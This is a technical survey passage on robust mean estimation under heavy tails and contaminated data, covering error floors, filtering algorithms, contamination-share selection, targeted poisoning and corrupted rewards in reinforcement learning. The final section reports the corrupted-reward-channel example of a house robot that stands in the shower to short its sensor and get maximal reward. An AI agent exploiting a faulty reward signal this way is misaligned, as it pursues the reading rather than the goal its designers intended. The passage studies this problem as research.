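An older estimator splits the data into k blocks of m observations, averages each block, and takes the median of the k averages. It does not use σ. Nemirovsky and Yudin used a version of it in 1983 in work on optimisation.

The proof has two steps. A block average has standard deviation σ/√m, so by Chebyshev's inequality it lies more than 2σ/√m from the true mean with probability at most 1/4. Call such a block bad. The median can be that far off only if at least half the blocks are bad, whereas the expected number is at most k/4. The blocks are independent, so Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of exceeding that expectation by another k/4 to

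exp(−2k·(1/4)²) = exp(−k/8).

Setting k = 8 log(1/δ) makes this equal to δ, and the guaranteed error is then 2σ/√m, or about σ√(32 log(1/δ)/n).

For n = 10,000 at 99% confidence, 8 log 100 is 36.8, so the statistician needs 37 blocks of 270 observations, with ten left over. The guaranteed error is 2σ/√270 = 0.12σ. Devroye and colleagues' proof uses about log(1/δ) blocks and allows a wider tolerance for each. With five blocks of 2,000, it also guarantees an error of 0.12σ.

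This guarantee is slightly worse than the 0.10σ that Chebyshev's inequality gives for the sample mean. Median-of-means has the smaller guaranteed error only above about 99.4% confidence. At a failure probability of one in a million, the guaranteed error is 0.21σ for median-of-means and 10σ for the sample mean. The guarantee also overstates the error on well-behaved data. On normal data, the median of 37 block averages is within about 0.032σ of the true mean with 99% probability, close to the sample mean's 0.026σ.

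The block averages keep the estimate near the mean even when the distribution is skewed. In the earlier example, 1% of policyholders claim 100,000 and the rest claim nothing, so the mean claim is 1,000. A block of 270 policyholders contains 2.7 claims on average, and the median block nearly always contains two or three, which gives an estimate of 741 or 1,111. These estimates are coarse, but their errors are well within the guaranteed bound of 0.12σ, which is about 1,200 here.

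The insurer can compute the 741 or 1,111 without knowing σ, because no step of the procedure uses the variance. It needs σ to compute the 1,200, because every statement about the procedure's accuracy depends on the variance.

If the variance is infinite but the average of |x − μ|^p around the mean μ is finite for some p between 1 and 2, the error shrinks more slowly than it does with finite variance. Devroye and colleagues show that no estimator can guarantee an error of smaller order than (log(1/δ)/n)^(1−1/p), and median-of-means attains this rate with a suitable number of blocks. At p = 1.5, halving the error takes eight times as much data instead of four.

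### One estimate for every confidence level

The survey *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (2019) notes that Catoni's estimator has the disadvantage of requiring σ, which median-of-means does not, but that both depend on δ. With median-of-means, someone who wants 99% confidence must divide the same data differently from someone who wants 99.9999%, and the two may report different estimates. Devroye and colleagues asked when a single estimate can work for a range of confidence levels.

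They prove that no single estimator can be accurate at both moderate and extremely high confidence for all distributions with finite variance. Their argument uses counts of rare events that follow Poisson distributions, for which only the total count is informative. Suppose the total is 40. If the expected total is 40, this result is ordinary, and an estimator that is accurate at moderate confidence must return something near 40. If the expected total is 10, a count of 40 or more has probability 7 × 10⁻¹³. An estimate of 40 would then be wrong by 9.5 standard deviations, an error that has probability only 10⁻²¹ under a normal distribution. An estimator designed for extremely high confidence must therefore return less than 40. A larger constant L allows one estimator to meet both requirements in this example, but the conflict returns when the two expected totals are further apart.

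Knowing the variance removes the conflict, because a Poisson variable's variance equals its mean and the two cases would have different variances. If σ is only known to lie between σ₁ and σ₂, a single estimator still works for confidence levels up to 1 − e^(−cn), for some constant c, with L proportional to σ₂/σ₁. Devroye and colleagues also build such estimators without knowing the variance for symmetric distributions and for distributions with bounded kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of (x − μ)/σ and equals 3 for normal data.

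### The best constant without the variance

Median-of-means has an error bound about four times the best possible, so it needs about 16 times as much data for the same guarantee. Lee and Valiant (2020), in *Optimal Sub-Gaussian Mean Estimation in ℝ*, removed this loss with an estimator that requires δ as input but not σ. For every distribution with finite variance, its error is at most (1 + o(1))·σ√(2 log(1/δ)/n), where the o(1) term vanishes as δ and log(1/δ)/n both tend to zero.

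The estimator starts from a median-of-means estimate κ. It then discards a fraction min(c(xᵢ − κ)², 1) of each observation, with c chosen so that the fractions add up to ⅓ log(1/δ). The final estimate is κ plus the average of the deviations xᵢ − κ, each reduced by its discarded fraction. At 99% confidence (δ = 0.01), the discarded fractions add up to about one and a half observations, whatever the sample size.

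The data determine the cut-off. If 10,000 observations have standard deviation 1 and no extreme values, c is about 0.00015, and an observation one standard deviation from κ loses only 0.015% of its weight. If one observation is instead 1,000, the estimator discards it completely, which uses one observation's worth of the total and leaves about half an observation's worth for the rest. The factor ⅓ corrects for skewness. When a sample contains a few rare values, their number approximately follows a Poisson distribution, and the range of likely counts is centred about ⅓ log(1/δ) above the expected count.

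The next table gives guaranteed errors for 10,000 observations. The figures for Lee and Valiant leave out the o(1) term, so they are slightly below Catoni's. The adaptive version of Catoni's estimator is the one with 191 variance bounds.

| Estimator | User supplies | 99% confidence | One failure in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample mean, normal data | nothing | 0.026σ | 0.049σ |
| Sample mean, worst case | nothing | 0.10σ | 10σ |
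| Catoni | δ and σ | 0.033σ | 0.054σ |
| Catoni, adaptive | δ and a range for σ | 0.097σ | 0.13σ |
| Median-of-means | δ | 0.12σ | 0.21σ |
| Lee and Valiant | δ | 0.030σ | 0.053σ |

The trimmed mean is also sub-Gaussian if it trims very little. *Robust multivariate mean estimation* (2019) credits Oliveira and Orenstein with proving that removing a share of order log(1/δ)/n at each end is enough. With the constant set to 1, that is about five observations out of 10,000, compared with 1,000 for the classical 10% trimmed mean. In the insurance example, 10% trimming removes every claim and gives an estimate of 0. Removing five observations at each end leaves about 95 of the 100 claims and gives about 950. *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean* (Oliveira, Orenstein and Rico, 2025) shows that under slightly stronger assumptions, the probabilities of large errors closely match those of a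 normal distribution, even for extremely rare errors. It also proves that the trimmed mean is optimal up to constants under weaker moment assumptions and adversarial contamination.

### Error bars need more than a finite variance

Turning an error of 0.12σ into a confidence interval requires an upper bound on σ. Bandit algorithms have the same difficulty because, as Do and Nguyen (2026) point out in *Visible Tails*, they need a width they can compute as well as an accurate estimate. The algorithm based on Catoni's estimator in *Bandits with heavy tail* (2012) assumes a known upper bound on the variances. By Bahadur and Savage's theorem, no useful interval is valid for every distribution with finite variance, so each method adds an assumption about the distribution's shape.

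Catoni assumed a known upper bound on the kurtosis, which limits how much of the variance can come from values too rare to appear in the sample. The variance can then be estimated reliably, and in large samples his interval is as narrow as if the variance were known. But the insurance claims have a kurtosis of 98, and at 99% confidence his condition for estimating their variance requires about 19,000 observations. Lee and Valiant note that some power laws, which describe certain real data well, have finite variance and infinite kurtosis. *Can we have it all?* (2025) also constructs intervals with guaranteed coverage in finite samples, and handles an unknown variance by controlling the risk of underestimating it.

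Devroye and colleagues instead use the spread of the block averages. Their interval runs from the first quartile of the block averages to the third. It is valid if a block average has at least a one-in-three chance of falling on each side of the true mean. Symmetric distributions always satisfy this, and others do once the blocks are large enough, but one cannot tell from the data how large that is. For 10,000 policyholders at 99% confidence, the method uses 354 blocks of about 28. Three quarters of such blocks contain no claim, so more than half the time the interval is the single point 0, which misses the true mean of 1,000.

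*Sub-Gaussian Confidence Intervals for Heavy-Tailed Data* replaces this condition with a number α between 0 and 1. With ξ = (x − μ)/σ, α is the largest γ for which values with ξ² ≤ nγ/log(1/δ) contribute at least a share γ of the variance. The product nα acts as an effective sample size, and the best possible interval has length of order

σ√(log(1/δ)/(nα)).

For normal data and moderate δ, α is close to 1. The variable from the previous section equals −1 with probability 0.9999 and 9,999 otherwise. With 10,000 observations at 99% confidence, its α is only about 0.0001, so the effective sample size is about one. With about 46,000 or more observations, its α is 1, because the rare value then falls within the limit on ξ².

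To construct the interval, the statistician computes each block's variance around a median-of-means estimate and takes the median of these variances. With high probability, this median is between ασ²/4 and 10σ². It may be too small by a factor of order α, so the interval's width includes a factor of 1/√α. Computing the interval therefore requires a lower bound on α.

The data cannot provide that bound. Two distributions show why when n = 10,000, the confidence level is 99% and α = 0.1. The first is normal with mean 0.068 and standard deviation 1, except that each observation has a 0.046% chance of being −147 instead. These rare values bring the overall mean to 0 and raise the standard deviation to about 3.3. The second is the same except that the rare value is 0, so its mean stays at about 0.068. A sample from either distribution has a 1% chance of containing no rare values, and such a sample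 cannot show which distribution it came from. If the interval computed from it excludes 0, the interval is wrong for the first distribution. If the interval includes 0, then for the second distribution it is either wrong or at least 0.068 long. The probabilities of these three failures add up to at least about 1%, so no method can keep all three below 0.3%. Up to constant factors in the length and the failure probability, a method that is valid for the first distribution therefore cannot guarantee an interval shorter than 0.068 for the second. A statistician who knew that the data were as well behaved as the second distribution could guarantee one about a third as long.

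The paper's simulations used an assumed lower bound of 0.25 on α and generated data with α equal to 1, 0.25 and 0.1. At 0.1, Student's t interval and the interval of Devroye and colleagues both missed the mean more often than their stated error rates. The new interval was wider and kept its stated coverage, although the theorem does not guarantee this when α is below the assumed bound.

### Heavy tails compared with false data

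All these intervals assume that extreme values are genuine. Median-of-means also works with a few false values, since each affects only one block, but it fails if their number grows with the sample. If 5% of 10,000 standard normal scores are changed to 100, each of the 37 blocks contains about 13 false scores, and the estimate moves to about 5, as the sample mean does. With 2,000 blocks of five, most blocks contain no false score, and Chebyshev's inequality guarantees an error of at most about 0.9σ. To choose that block size, the statistician needs an upper limit on ε.

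Conversely, protection against false data also protects against heavy tails. Cherapanamjeri and Lee (2024) prove this for every estimation problem with independent, identically distributed data in *Heavy-tailed Contamination is Easier than Adversarial Contamination*. A rough calculation for the mean makes this plausible. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most a share log(1/δ)/n of the observations should lie more than σ√(n/log(1/δ)) from the mean. For n = 10,000 at 99% confidence, that is about five observations beyond 47σ. Suppose an estimator treats these observations as false data, so that the false share is ε = log(1/δ)/n. Diakonikolas and Kane show that contamination causes an error of order σ√ε when the clean distribution has bounded variance. Here that equals σ√(log(1/δ)/n), the sub-Gaussian rate.

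For high-dimensional means, Cherapanamjeri and Lee also find evidence that the converse fails. They construct an estimator that is optimal for heavy-tailed data, but any procedure that uses it as a black box on adversarially corrupted data must first remove almost all the outliers. They conclude that heavy tails are likely the easier problem. The result rules out one way of adapting heavy-tail methods to corrupted data, but an algorithm that examines the estimator's inner workings might still do better.

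## 2016–2025: unknown share of corrupted data and unknown shape of the clean data

More data reduces the error caused by heavy tails, but it cannot remove all the error caused by a fixed share of corrupted data. The remaining error depends on what the statistician can assume about the clean distribution. Most methods also require the contamination share ε as an input, although in estimation, knowing ε reduces the error by only a constant factor.

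### The error that remains with infinite data

Loh's argument about the median extends to any class of clean distributions. If an adversary can make two distributions in the class whose means are 2b apart look identical, every estimate is wrong by at least b for one of them.

The adversary can do this if the distributions are close enough. Let p₁ and p₂ be their densities, and let D be their total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. The function (1−ε)·max(p₁, p₂) integrates to (1−ε)(1 + D). If D = ε/(1−ε), this integral is exactly 1, so the function is a density. It is at least as large as both (1−ε)p₁ and (1−ε)p₂ everywhere, so the adversary can make up the difference from either one with false data. The floor for a class of clean distributions is therefore at least half the distance between the means of any two members that are this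 close.

For two normal distributions with known standard deviation σ and means 2b apart, D = 2Φ(b/σ) − 1. At ε = 1% this gives b = 0.0127σ, which is also the median's worst-case error under Huber contamination.

The floor is higher if the statistician knows only that the tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. Suppose the contaminated data follow a standard normal distribution. The false data may be the top 1%, which would make the clean mean −0.027, or the bottom 1%, which would make it +0.027. Knowing that the clean data are exactly normal would rule out both explanations, because a normal distribution with one tail cut off is no longer normal. For small ε, the floor is approximately ε√(2 log(1/ε)), because the top share ε of a normal distribution begins about √(2 log(1/ε)) standard deviations from the centre.

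If only the variance is limited, the rare values can lie much further out. Suppose 98% of the data equal 0, 1% equal 10σ and 1% equal −10σ. If the values at −10σ are corrupted, the clean mean is about 0.1σ, and if those at 10σ are corrupted, it is about −0.1σ. Either way, the clean variance is about σ². In general, a share ε of values at distance σ/√ε adds ε × σ²/ε = σ² to the variance and shifts the mean by ε × σ/√ε = σ√ε.

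The table gives errors that no estimator can be guaranteed to stay below, calculated from these three constructions.

| Known about the clean data | Order of the floor | ε = 0.1% | ε = 1% | ε = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, with known σ | ε | 0.0013σ | 0.0127σ | 0.14σ |
| Tails no heavier than a normal's | ε√log(1/ε) | 0.0034σ | 0.027σ | 0.20σ |
| Variance at most σ² | √ε | 0.032σ | 0.10σ | 0.35σ |

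Knowing the shape of the clean data helps most when little of the data is corrupted. At ε = 10% the error floor for bounded variance is 2.5 times the floor for normal data, and at 0.1% it is 25 times as high. *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance* (Lai, Rao and Vempala, 2016) covers an intermediate case in which the fourth moment is also bounded. The floor is then of order ε^(3/4), or about 0.03σ at ε = 1% if we ignore constants.

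In one dimension, simple estimators achieve errors within a constant factor of all these lower bounds. Diakonikolas and Kane use the median for normal data and a trimmed mean for the two wider classes. Unlike the median, the trimmed mean requires a value of ε to set how much data to trim.

### Many measurements per record

Now suppose each record contains d independent measurements, each with standard deviation 1, and the statistician wants to estimate all d means. The error is the straight-line distance between the estimated and true mean vectors. The lower bounds on the error stay the same order for every d, but the simple estimators no longer achieve them.

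At ε = 10%, false records that are high in every measurement move each measurement's median by 0.14. With d = 500, the total error is 0.14 × √500, or about 3.1. John Tukey's multivariate median avoids this growth by considering the data along every direction. Its error is of order ε for normal data, but computing this median is NP-hard, so a fast general algorithm is unlikely to exist. Diakonikolas and Kane describe an alternative that checks only finitely many directions, but their number grows exponentially with d.

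Removing records that look odd doesn't solve the problem either. A genuine record's distance from the true centre combines 500 independent deviations, so it is almost always close to √500, or 22.4. An adversary can place a tight cluster of false records at the same distance, so that none of them is unusually far out. If the cluster contains 10% of the data, it moves the sample mean by 2.2.

### Filtering by variance

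In 2016 two groups independently published fast algorithms whose error grows very slowly with d or not at all. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2016) uses the fact that false records cannot move the mean far without also raising the variance in some direction. If a share ε of the records moves the mean by Δ, those records lie on average Δ/ε from the centre in the direction of the shift, so they add about ε(Δ/ε)² = Δ²/ε to the variance in that direction. The cluster just described adds about 50 to the variance in a direction where the clean variance is 1.

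Their filter, for clean normal data with known covariance, rescales the data so that the variance is 1 in every direction and then repeats these steps:

1. Compute the mean and covariance of the remaining records, and find the direction in which they vary most.
2. If the variance in that direction is close enough to 1, stop and return the mean.
3. Otherwise, find a distance from the centre along that direction beyond which there are many more records than a normal distribution would produce.
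4. Remove the records beyond that distance and start again.

*Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (Anderson and Phillips, 2025) describes an implementation that stops once the largest variance is at most 1 + 3ε log(1/ε), or 1.69 at ε = 10%. If the remaining false records shift the mean by Δ, then roughly Δ²/ε ≤ 3ε log(1/ε), so Δ is at most ε√(3 log(1/ε)), or 0.26 at the same ε. The allowance of 3ε log(1/ε) cannot be much smaller, because an adversary who may also delete genuine extreme records can lower the variance by order ε log(1/ε) and then add false records that bring it back to normal.

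Lai and colleagues' algorithm first discards or down-weights records that are too far from a rough centre. This limits the total variance that false records can add across all d directions, so at least half the directions contain little of it. The sample mean is accurate in those directions, so the algorithm can keep it there without identifying the bad direction exactly. It then repeats the procedure on the other half and takes a median when one direction is left. Each halving adds some error, which gives a total of order ε√log d. Their program took a couple of seconds on a laptop to process 5,000 records with 500 measurements each.

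### What is lost without the clean covariance

The filter compares the data with a known clean covariance to decide whether to stop and which records to remove. If the clean variance is unknown and the largest variance in the data is 50, the filter cannot distinguish a false cluster from a measurement that really varies that much.

If the statistician knows only that the clean variance is at most σ² in every direction, false records can add variance of order σ² wherever the clean variance is smaller. A share ε of false records that shifts the mean by Δ adds variance of about Δ²/ε, so the shift can reach order σ√ε, the same order as the lowest achievable error for data with bounded variance. Lai and colleagues' guarantees show this loss for normal data. Their error is proportional to ε if the clean variance is the same in every direction, even if its size is unknown, and to √ε if the covariance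 is arbitrary. With more data and a small enough ε, they improve the rate for arbitrary covariance to ε^(3/4).

For normal data, a statistician can instead estimate the covariance robustly and then rescale the data. A normal distribution's covariance determines its fourth moments, so a similar filter can test the products of pairs of measurements. Diakonikolas and colleagues obtained an error nearly proportional to ε this way. However, there are about d²/2 such products, and the number of records needed rises from order d/ε² to order d²/ε². For d = 500 and ε = 10%, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 25 million records instead of 50,000.

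The filter can fail even when the clean covariance is known, if its threshold ignores sampling error. Anderson and Phillips tested 500 records with 500 measurements each and 10% contamination. With so few records, the largest variance in a clean sample is about 4, well above the original filter's threshold of 1.69, so the filter keeps deleting genuine records. Its average error was 13.5, compared with 2.5 for the sample mean. With a threshold that allowed for the sample size, the error fell to 1.07, close to the error of about 1.05 from averaging only the genuine records.

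They also tested the methods on real data, whose clean covariance is unknown. The records were numerical representations of cat photographs from pretrained image models, contaminated with dog photographs. The corrected filter failed badly at every contamination level, although it had worked well on simulated normal data. The most accurate method was quantum entropy scoring, a 2019 variant of the filter that scores each record over many directions at once. Its estimate was close to the average of the cat data alone. This result is encouraging, but no theorem guarantees it for these data.

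### Symmetry instead of moments

The error floors of order √ε and ε√log(1/ε) came from clean distributions with a rare group of values, or a missing tail, on one side only. Requiring the clean distribution to be symmetric rules out those examples. *Robust Mean Estimation Without Moments for Symmetric Distributions* (Novikov, Steurer and Tiegel, 2023) shows that symmetry can replace any limit on the tails, even in high dimensions.

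The Cauchy distribution, for example, has such heavy tails that it has no mean or variance, but it is symmetric about a centre. In one dimension, 1% Huber contamination moves its median by at most 0.016 of its scale, hardly more than the 0.0127 for normal data. Novikov and colleagues obtain a similar result for many Cauchy measurements at once. They require that each measurement be symmetric and fall within some distance ρ of its centre at least 1% of the time. The directions of the deviations must also be independent of each other and of their sizes. A fast algorithm then has error of order

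ρ·(√(d log d/n) + ε√log(1/ε)).

The user does not have to supply ρ. The algorithm combines filtering with the clipping idea behind Huber's estimator. Clipping the deviations gives them finite variance, and symmetry keeps their mean at zero. Because the directions are independent, the clipped deviations are also uncorrelated, so the filter can check them for unusual variance even though the original data have no finite variance.

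Only the clean distribution has to be symmetric, so the false data may all lie on one side. Stone's adaptive estimator also needed the contamination to be symmetric. But the symmetry assumption does not fit the insurer from the earlier sections, whose clean claims are very skewed.

Novikov and colleagues also treat elliptical distributions, which are symmetric distributions stretched by different amounts in different directions. If the stretching is unknown, their algorithms have error proportional to √k·ε^(1−1/(2k)) for a chosen whole number k, and the data and computing time they need grow roughly like dᵏ. At k = 2 the error is of order ε^(3/4). At the time, no known fast algorithm improved on order √ε for all distributions with normal-like tails and unknown covariance.

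### Guessing the contamination share

Many robust algorithms require an upper limit β on the share of corrupted data. If the true share ε is at most β, they guarantee an error of at most f(β), where f is a known increasing function. If ε is larger than β, the error can be arbitrarily large. A cautious user therefore picks a large β and accepts a poor guarantee even when the data are almost clean.

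Lepski's method, which Catoni applied to an unknown variance, also works when the share of corrupted data is unknown. Oleg Lepski developed it around 1990 to estimate curves of unknown smoothness. *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level* (Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar, 2022) gives a short geometric proof that applies to any estimation algorithm with a guarantee of this form.

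The user runs the algorithm for each guess β on a grid and draws an interval of half-width f(β), or a ball in several dimensions, around each estimate. As in Catoni's version, the answer is the center of the smallest interval that overlaps all the larger ones. In the following example, f(β) = 2β, and the user doesn't know that the true value is 0 or that the true contamination share is 8%.

| Assumed share β | Estimate | Interval | Overlaps all intervals for larger β |
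|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.5 | −0.3 to 1.3 | yes |
| 20% | 0.3 | −0.1 to 0.7 | yes |
| 10% | −0.1 | −0.3 to 0.1 | yes |
| 5% | 0.6 | 0.5 to 0.7 | no |
| 2.5% | 0.9 | 0.85 to 0.95 | no |

The user chooses −0.1. The two smallest guesses are below the true share, so their estimates have no guarantee, and here they conflict with the others. The interval around a bad estimate might happen to overlap every interval above it, but then the estimate cannot be very wrong.

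To see why, let β* be the smallest guess on the grid that is at least ε. The intervals for β* and every larger guess contain the true value, so they all overlap. The rule therefore chooses either β* or a smaller guess. If it chooses a smaller guess, that interval overlaps the one for β*, and both have half-widths of at most f(β*), so the two estimates are at most 2f(β*) apart. The estimate for β* is within f(β*) of the true value, so the chosen estimate is within 3f(β*).

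Jain and colleagues reduce the factor from 3 to 2. They find the smallest β for which the intervals for β and all larger guesses share a point, and return any such point. In the example, these are the intervals for 10%, 20% and 40%, which share the points from −0.1 to 0.1. The returned point lies in the interval for β*, so it is within f(β*) of the estimate for β* and within 2f(β*) of the truth. In many dimensions a common point can be hard to find, whereas the overlap rule needs only the distances between pairs of estimates.

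No rule that uses only the estimates can improve on the factor 2. Suppose two guesses have guarantees 0.01 and 1, and their estimates are 1.01 and 0. If the small guess is valid, the truth may be 1, and a rule with factor c must answer within 0.01c of it. If only the large guess is valid, the truth may be −1, and the rule must answer within c of it. The rule gets the same estimates in both cases, so one answer must meet both requirements. That is possible only if 1.01c ≥ 2, so c must be at least about 1.98. Smaller guarantees for the first guess bring this bound arbitrarily close to 2.

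The grid adds little to the error. If each guess is 1.1 times the next, β* is at most 1.1 times the true share, and fewer than 70 runs cover every share from 50% down to 0.1%. As with the median, the statistician doesn't learn how accurate the estimate is, and can't work it out from the selected β because that β may be below ε.

### Why the scale and the share cannot both be unknown

The grid method requires the function f, which usually depends on the scale of the clean data. For data with bounded variance, f is a multiple of σ√β, so the user must know σ or an upper bound on it.

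Sometimes a rough estimate of the scale is enough. Jain and colleagues consider a random network in which every pair of nodes is linked with the same unknown probability, and an adversary controls the links of some nodes. The algorithm's error depends on that probability, so they first estimate the probability assuming the largest contamination share the algorithm can tolerate, then use that estimate to calculate f for all the other guesses. The final error is almost the same as if f had been known.

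This approach does not work for every distribution with finite variance. Suppose 90% of the reports equal 0 and 10% equal some number v. If all the reports are genuine, then ε = 0, the mean is v/10 and σ = 0.3v. If the reports of v are false, then ε = 10%, every genuine report is 0, and both the mean and σ are 0. Since σ√ε is 0 in both cases, a method with error proportional to σ√ε would have to return both v/10 and 0 for the same data, which is impossible. Jain and colleagues use this example to show that no algorithm can have such a guarantee when both σ and ε are unknown, even if a small fixed error is also allowed.

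Knowing either ε or σ is enough. A statistician who knows ε can trim the right share from each end without knowing σ, and one who knows only σ can remove records until the rest have a plausible variance. *Robust Mean Estimation in High Dimensions via ℓ₀ Minimization* (Liu, Deshmukh and Veeravalli, 2020) develops the second approach in high dimensions, using the smallest set of records whose removal brings the variance of the rest below a fixed multiple of σ² in every direction.

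Removing all the false records and a few extreme genuine ones would meet this condition, so the smallest set that meets it is no larger. The records left after removing the smallest set therefore overlap heavily with the genuine records. Both groups have limited variance, and removing a small share β of a group with variance σ² changes its mean by at most order σ√β, so the two means are within order σ√ε of each other. Finding the smallest set exactly takes too long, so Liu and colleagues approximate it with methods from compressed sensing, the study of how to find solutions with few non-zero entries.

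### What happens when the guess is wrong

Anderson and Phillips tested how much a wrong guess of the contaminated share matters. They fixed the true share at 20% and varied the assumed share from 1% to 46%. They did this for normal data with variance 1 in every direction, under two kinds of contamination, and for normal data with two other covariances. The corrected filter's error hardly changed. Quantum entropy scoring was equally stable if it could run until the data passed its variance test, because with a low guess it removed fewer records in each round but ran for more rounds. When they stopped it early, as they did in the experiments on real data, low guesses made it worse.

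Other methods were more sensitive to the guessed share of corrupted data. One that uses gradient descent to choose weights for the records was stable when the guess was too high but lost accuracy when it was too low. When each measurement is trimmed separately, the guess directly determines how many records are discarded. In two of the four settings, this method became less accurate as the guess rose and eventually did worse than the sample mean.

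The filter's stability is consistent with the result that σ and ε cannot both be unknown. Its corrected stopping rule depends on the number of records, the number of measurements and the clean covariance, but not on the assumed share of corrupted data. The filter was given the clean covariance in two of the settings and estimated an overall scale from the contaminated data in the other two. The contamination also followed fixed patterns, and an adversary who knew the algorithm and its parameters might do more damage.

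### When most of the data is false

Everything so far assumes that the genuine records are a majority. Suppose instead that only 20% are genuine. An adversary can arrange the data in five equal groups, each of which looks like a sample from a normal distribution with a different mean. Any of the five could be the genuine group, so no method can identify the right mean from the data.

Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant studied this case in *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2017). They used list-decodable learning, in which the algorithm returns a short list of candidate answers, at least one of which must be accurate.

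In one dimension, a simple procedure produces a short list of candidates, at least one of which is close to the true mean. Let q be the share of the data that is genuine, and suppose the genuine values have variance at most σ². By Chebyshev's inequality, at least half of them lie within √2σ of the true mean. The procedure repeatedly finds an interval of length 2√2σ that contains at least a share q/2 of the original values, adds its midpoint to the list, and deletes the values in it, until no such interval is left. Each deletion removes at least a share q/2 of the data, so the list has at most 2/q entries, or ten when q = 20%. The interval of the same length centered on the true mean contains at least a share q/2 of the values at the start and less than that at the end. Some deleted interval must therefore have overlapped it, and the midpoint of that interval is within 2√2σ of the true mean.

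This search would take too long in high dimensions. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant gave a polynomial-time algorithm that returns a list of order 1/q candidates, one of which has an error of order σ/√q, up to a logarithmic factor, whatever the dimension. The statistician needs to know σ and a lower bound on q.

To choose from the list, the statistician needs information from outside the data, such as a few verified records. These can be far too few to estimate the mean by themselves. If there are 25 verified records, each containing 50,000 independent measurements with standard deviation σ, their average is about σ√(50,000/25), or 45σ, from the true mean. The statistician can still use this average to pick the best candidate, because whether it is nearer to candidate A or candidate B depends only on its position along the line through A and B, and its standard error in that direction is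 σ/√25 = 0.2σ.

Suppose there are ten candidates and the measurements are normal. With 99% probability, the error of the verified average is below 0.65σ along all nine lines connecting the best candidate to the others. The candidate nearest to that average then has an error of at most three times the best candidate's, plus 1.3σ. If the best candidate is within 2.2σ of the true mean, the chosen one is within about 8σ, compared with 45σ for the verified records alone.

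### A poisoned coin

An adversary may want to change one prediction instead of the whole estimate. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a business that adds fake likes and comments to a social network's training data so that particular users see its posts.

The simplest version of the problem uses a coin that lands heads with unknown probability p. The learner sees n earlier tosses and must predict the next one. The adversary sees both the earlier tosses and the next toss, and may alter a share ε of the earlier ones (η in the paper). Without interference, the best prediction is the more likely side, which is wrong with probability min(p, 1 − p). The excess error is how much the learner's probability of error exceeds this.

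A learner who always predicts the majority can be wrong almost every time. With a million tosses of a fair coin, the share of heads is nearly always within 0.2 percentage points of 50%, so an adversary who can alter 1% of the tosses can choose which side has the majority. If the next toss will be heads, the adversary creates a majority of tails. Earlier work had shown that every deterministic learner has this weakness, so the learner has to make some predictions at random.

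Suppose the learner predicts heads with a probability that rises steadily from 0 when 40% of the tosses are heads to 1 when 60% are. The adversary can now change that probability by only 5 percentage points in either direction by altering 1% of the tosses. For a fair coin, the learner's error rises from 50% to 55%. In a large sample, the excess error is at most about 7.5 percentage points for any p.

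Chornomaz and colleagues prove that no learner can do much better. Let F(p) be the probability that the learner predicts heads after seeing unaltered tosses of a coin with bias p. If the learner has a small excess error without poisoning, F must be near 0 at p = ½ − √ε and near 1 at p = ½ + √ε. Divide the range between these two points into about 1/√ε pieces of width 2ε. F must rise by an amount of order √ε in at least one piece. If the coin's bias is in the middle of that piece, the adversary can make the data look like the lower end when the next toss is heads and like the upper end when it is tails. This raises the learner's error by about half the increase in F, so the excess error is of order √ε for any number of tosses. At ε = 1%, √ε is 10%.

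The same rate holds for more general prediction problems, with a factor for the complexity of the set of rules the learner can choose from. This complexity is usually measured by the VC dimension d, the largest number of cases that the rules can label in every possible way. The best possible excess error is of order √(dε), up to logarithmic factors. With d coins, each appears in only a share 1/d of the data, so an adversary who attacks only one coin can alter a share dε of its tosses. The learner that achieves this rate picks a rule at random, giving much higher probability to rules that make few errors on the training data. Seeing the learner's random numbers need not help the adversary, because any learner can be modified to keep its guarantee even then.

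If the clean labels contain no noise, so that some rule in the set predicts them all correctly, the best error is only of order dε, and a deterministic learner can achieve it. For d = 10 and ε = 0.1%, ignoring constants and logarithms, noise in the clean labels raises the error that the adversary can cause from 1% to 10%. More training data does not remove this difference, because for every learner there is a fixed clean distribution on which an adversary can force an excess error of order √(dε) at infinitely many sample sizes.

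## 2017–2026: reinforcement learning when the true reward is never observed

In the problems so far, false data came mixed with genuine data of the same kind. But a reward sensor can give the same false reading every time a robot stands in a particular place, in which case no number of visits will reveal the true reward for standing there.

The standard model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, each with a reward, and a set of actions. The current state and the chosen action determine the probability of each possible next state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the learner, or agent, looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

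Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, placed a faulty channel between the reward and the agent. State s has a true reward R(s) between 0 and 1, but the agent observes

R̂(s) = f_s(R(s)),

where the corruption function f_s can differ from state to state. Where the sensor works, f_s returns the true reward. In one of the paper's examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reading, so in that state f_s equals 1 whatever the true reward. Regret again counts true rewards, which this agent never sees, and the comparison is with the best policy for the actual process.

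### Every world has a reverse

Everitt and colleagues prove a "no free lunch" theorem for this model. If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, then every policy has a worst-case regret at least half that of the worst policy.

The proof pairs each world with its reverse. In the reversed world, the true reward of each state is 1 − R(s), and the corruption function turns a true reward x into f_s(1 − x). The two reversals cancel, so the agent observes the same rewards in both worlds and behaves the same way. At every step, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1.

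Suppose the robot spends each of 100 steps either in the shower or baking cakes, and its sensor shows a reward of 1 for the shower and 0 for the cakes. The true rewards either match these readings or are the reverse. A robot that showers for 70 steps loses 30 if the readings are right and 70 if they are reversed. However it divides its time, the two losses add up to 100, so one of them is at least 50. The worst policy can lose 100, which gives the factor of one half. The general proof uses the same sum for the world in which the best and worst policies differ most in reward.

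A robot that ignores its sensor and tosses a coin at every step expects to lose 50 in either world, so here no strategy has a better worst case. The problem is the same as with the coin that shows 55% heads, except that the corruption has no upper limit. Everitt and colleagues find this unsurprising, because unrestricted corruption leaves no connection between observed and true reward. Any guarantee therefore has to assume some restriction on the corruption.

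### Limits on where the sensor fails

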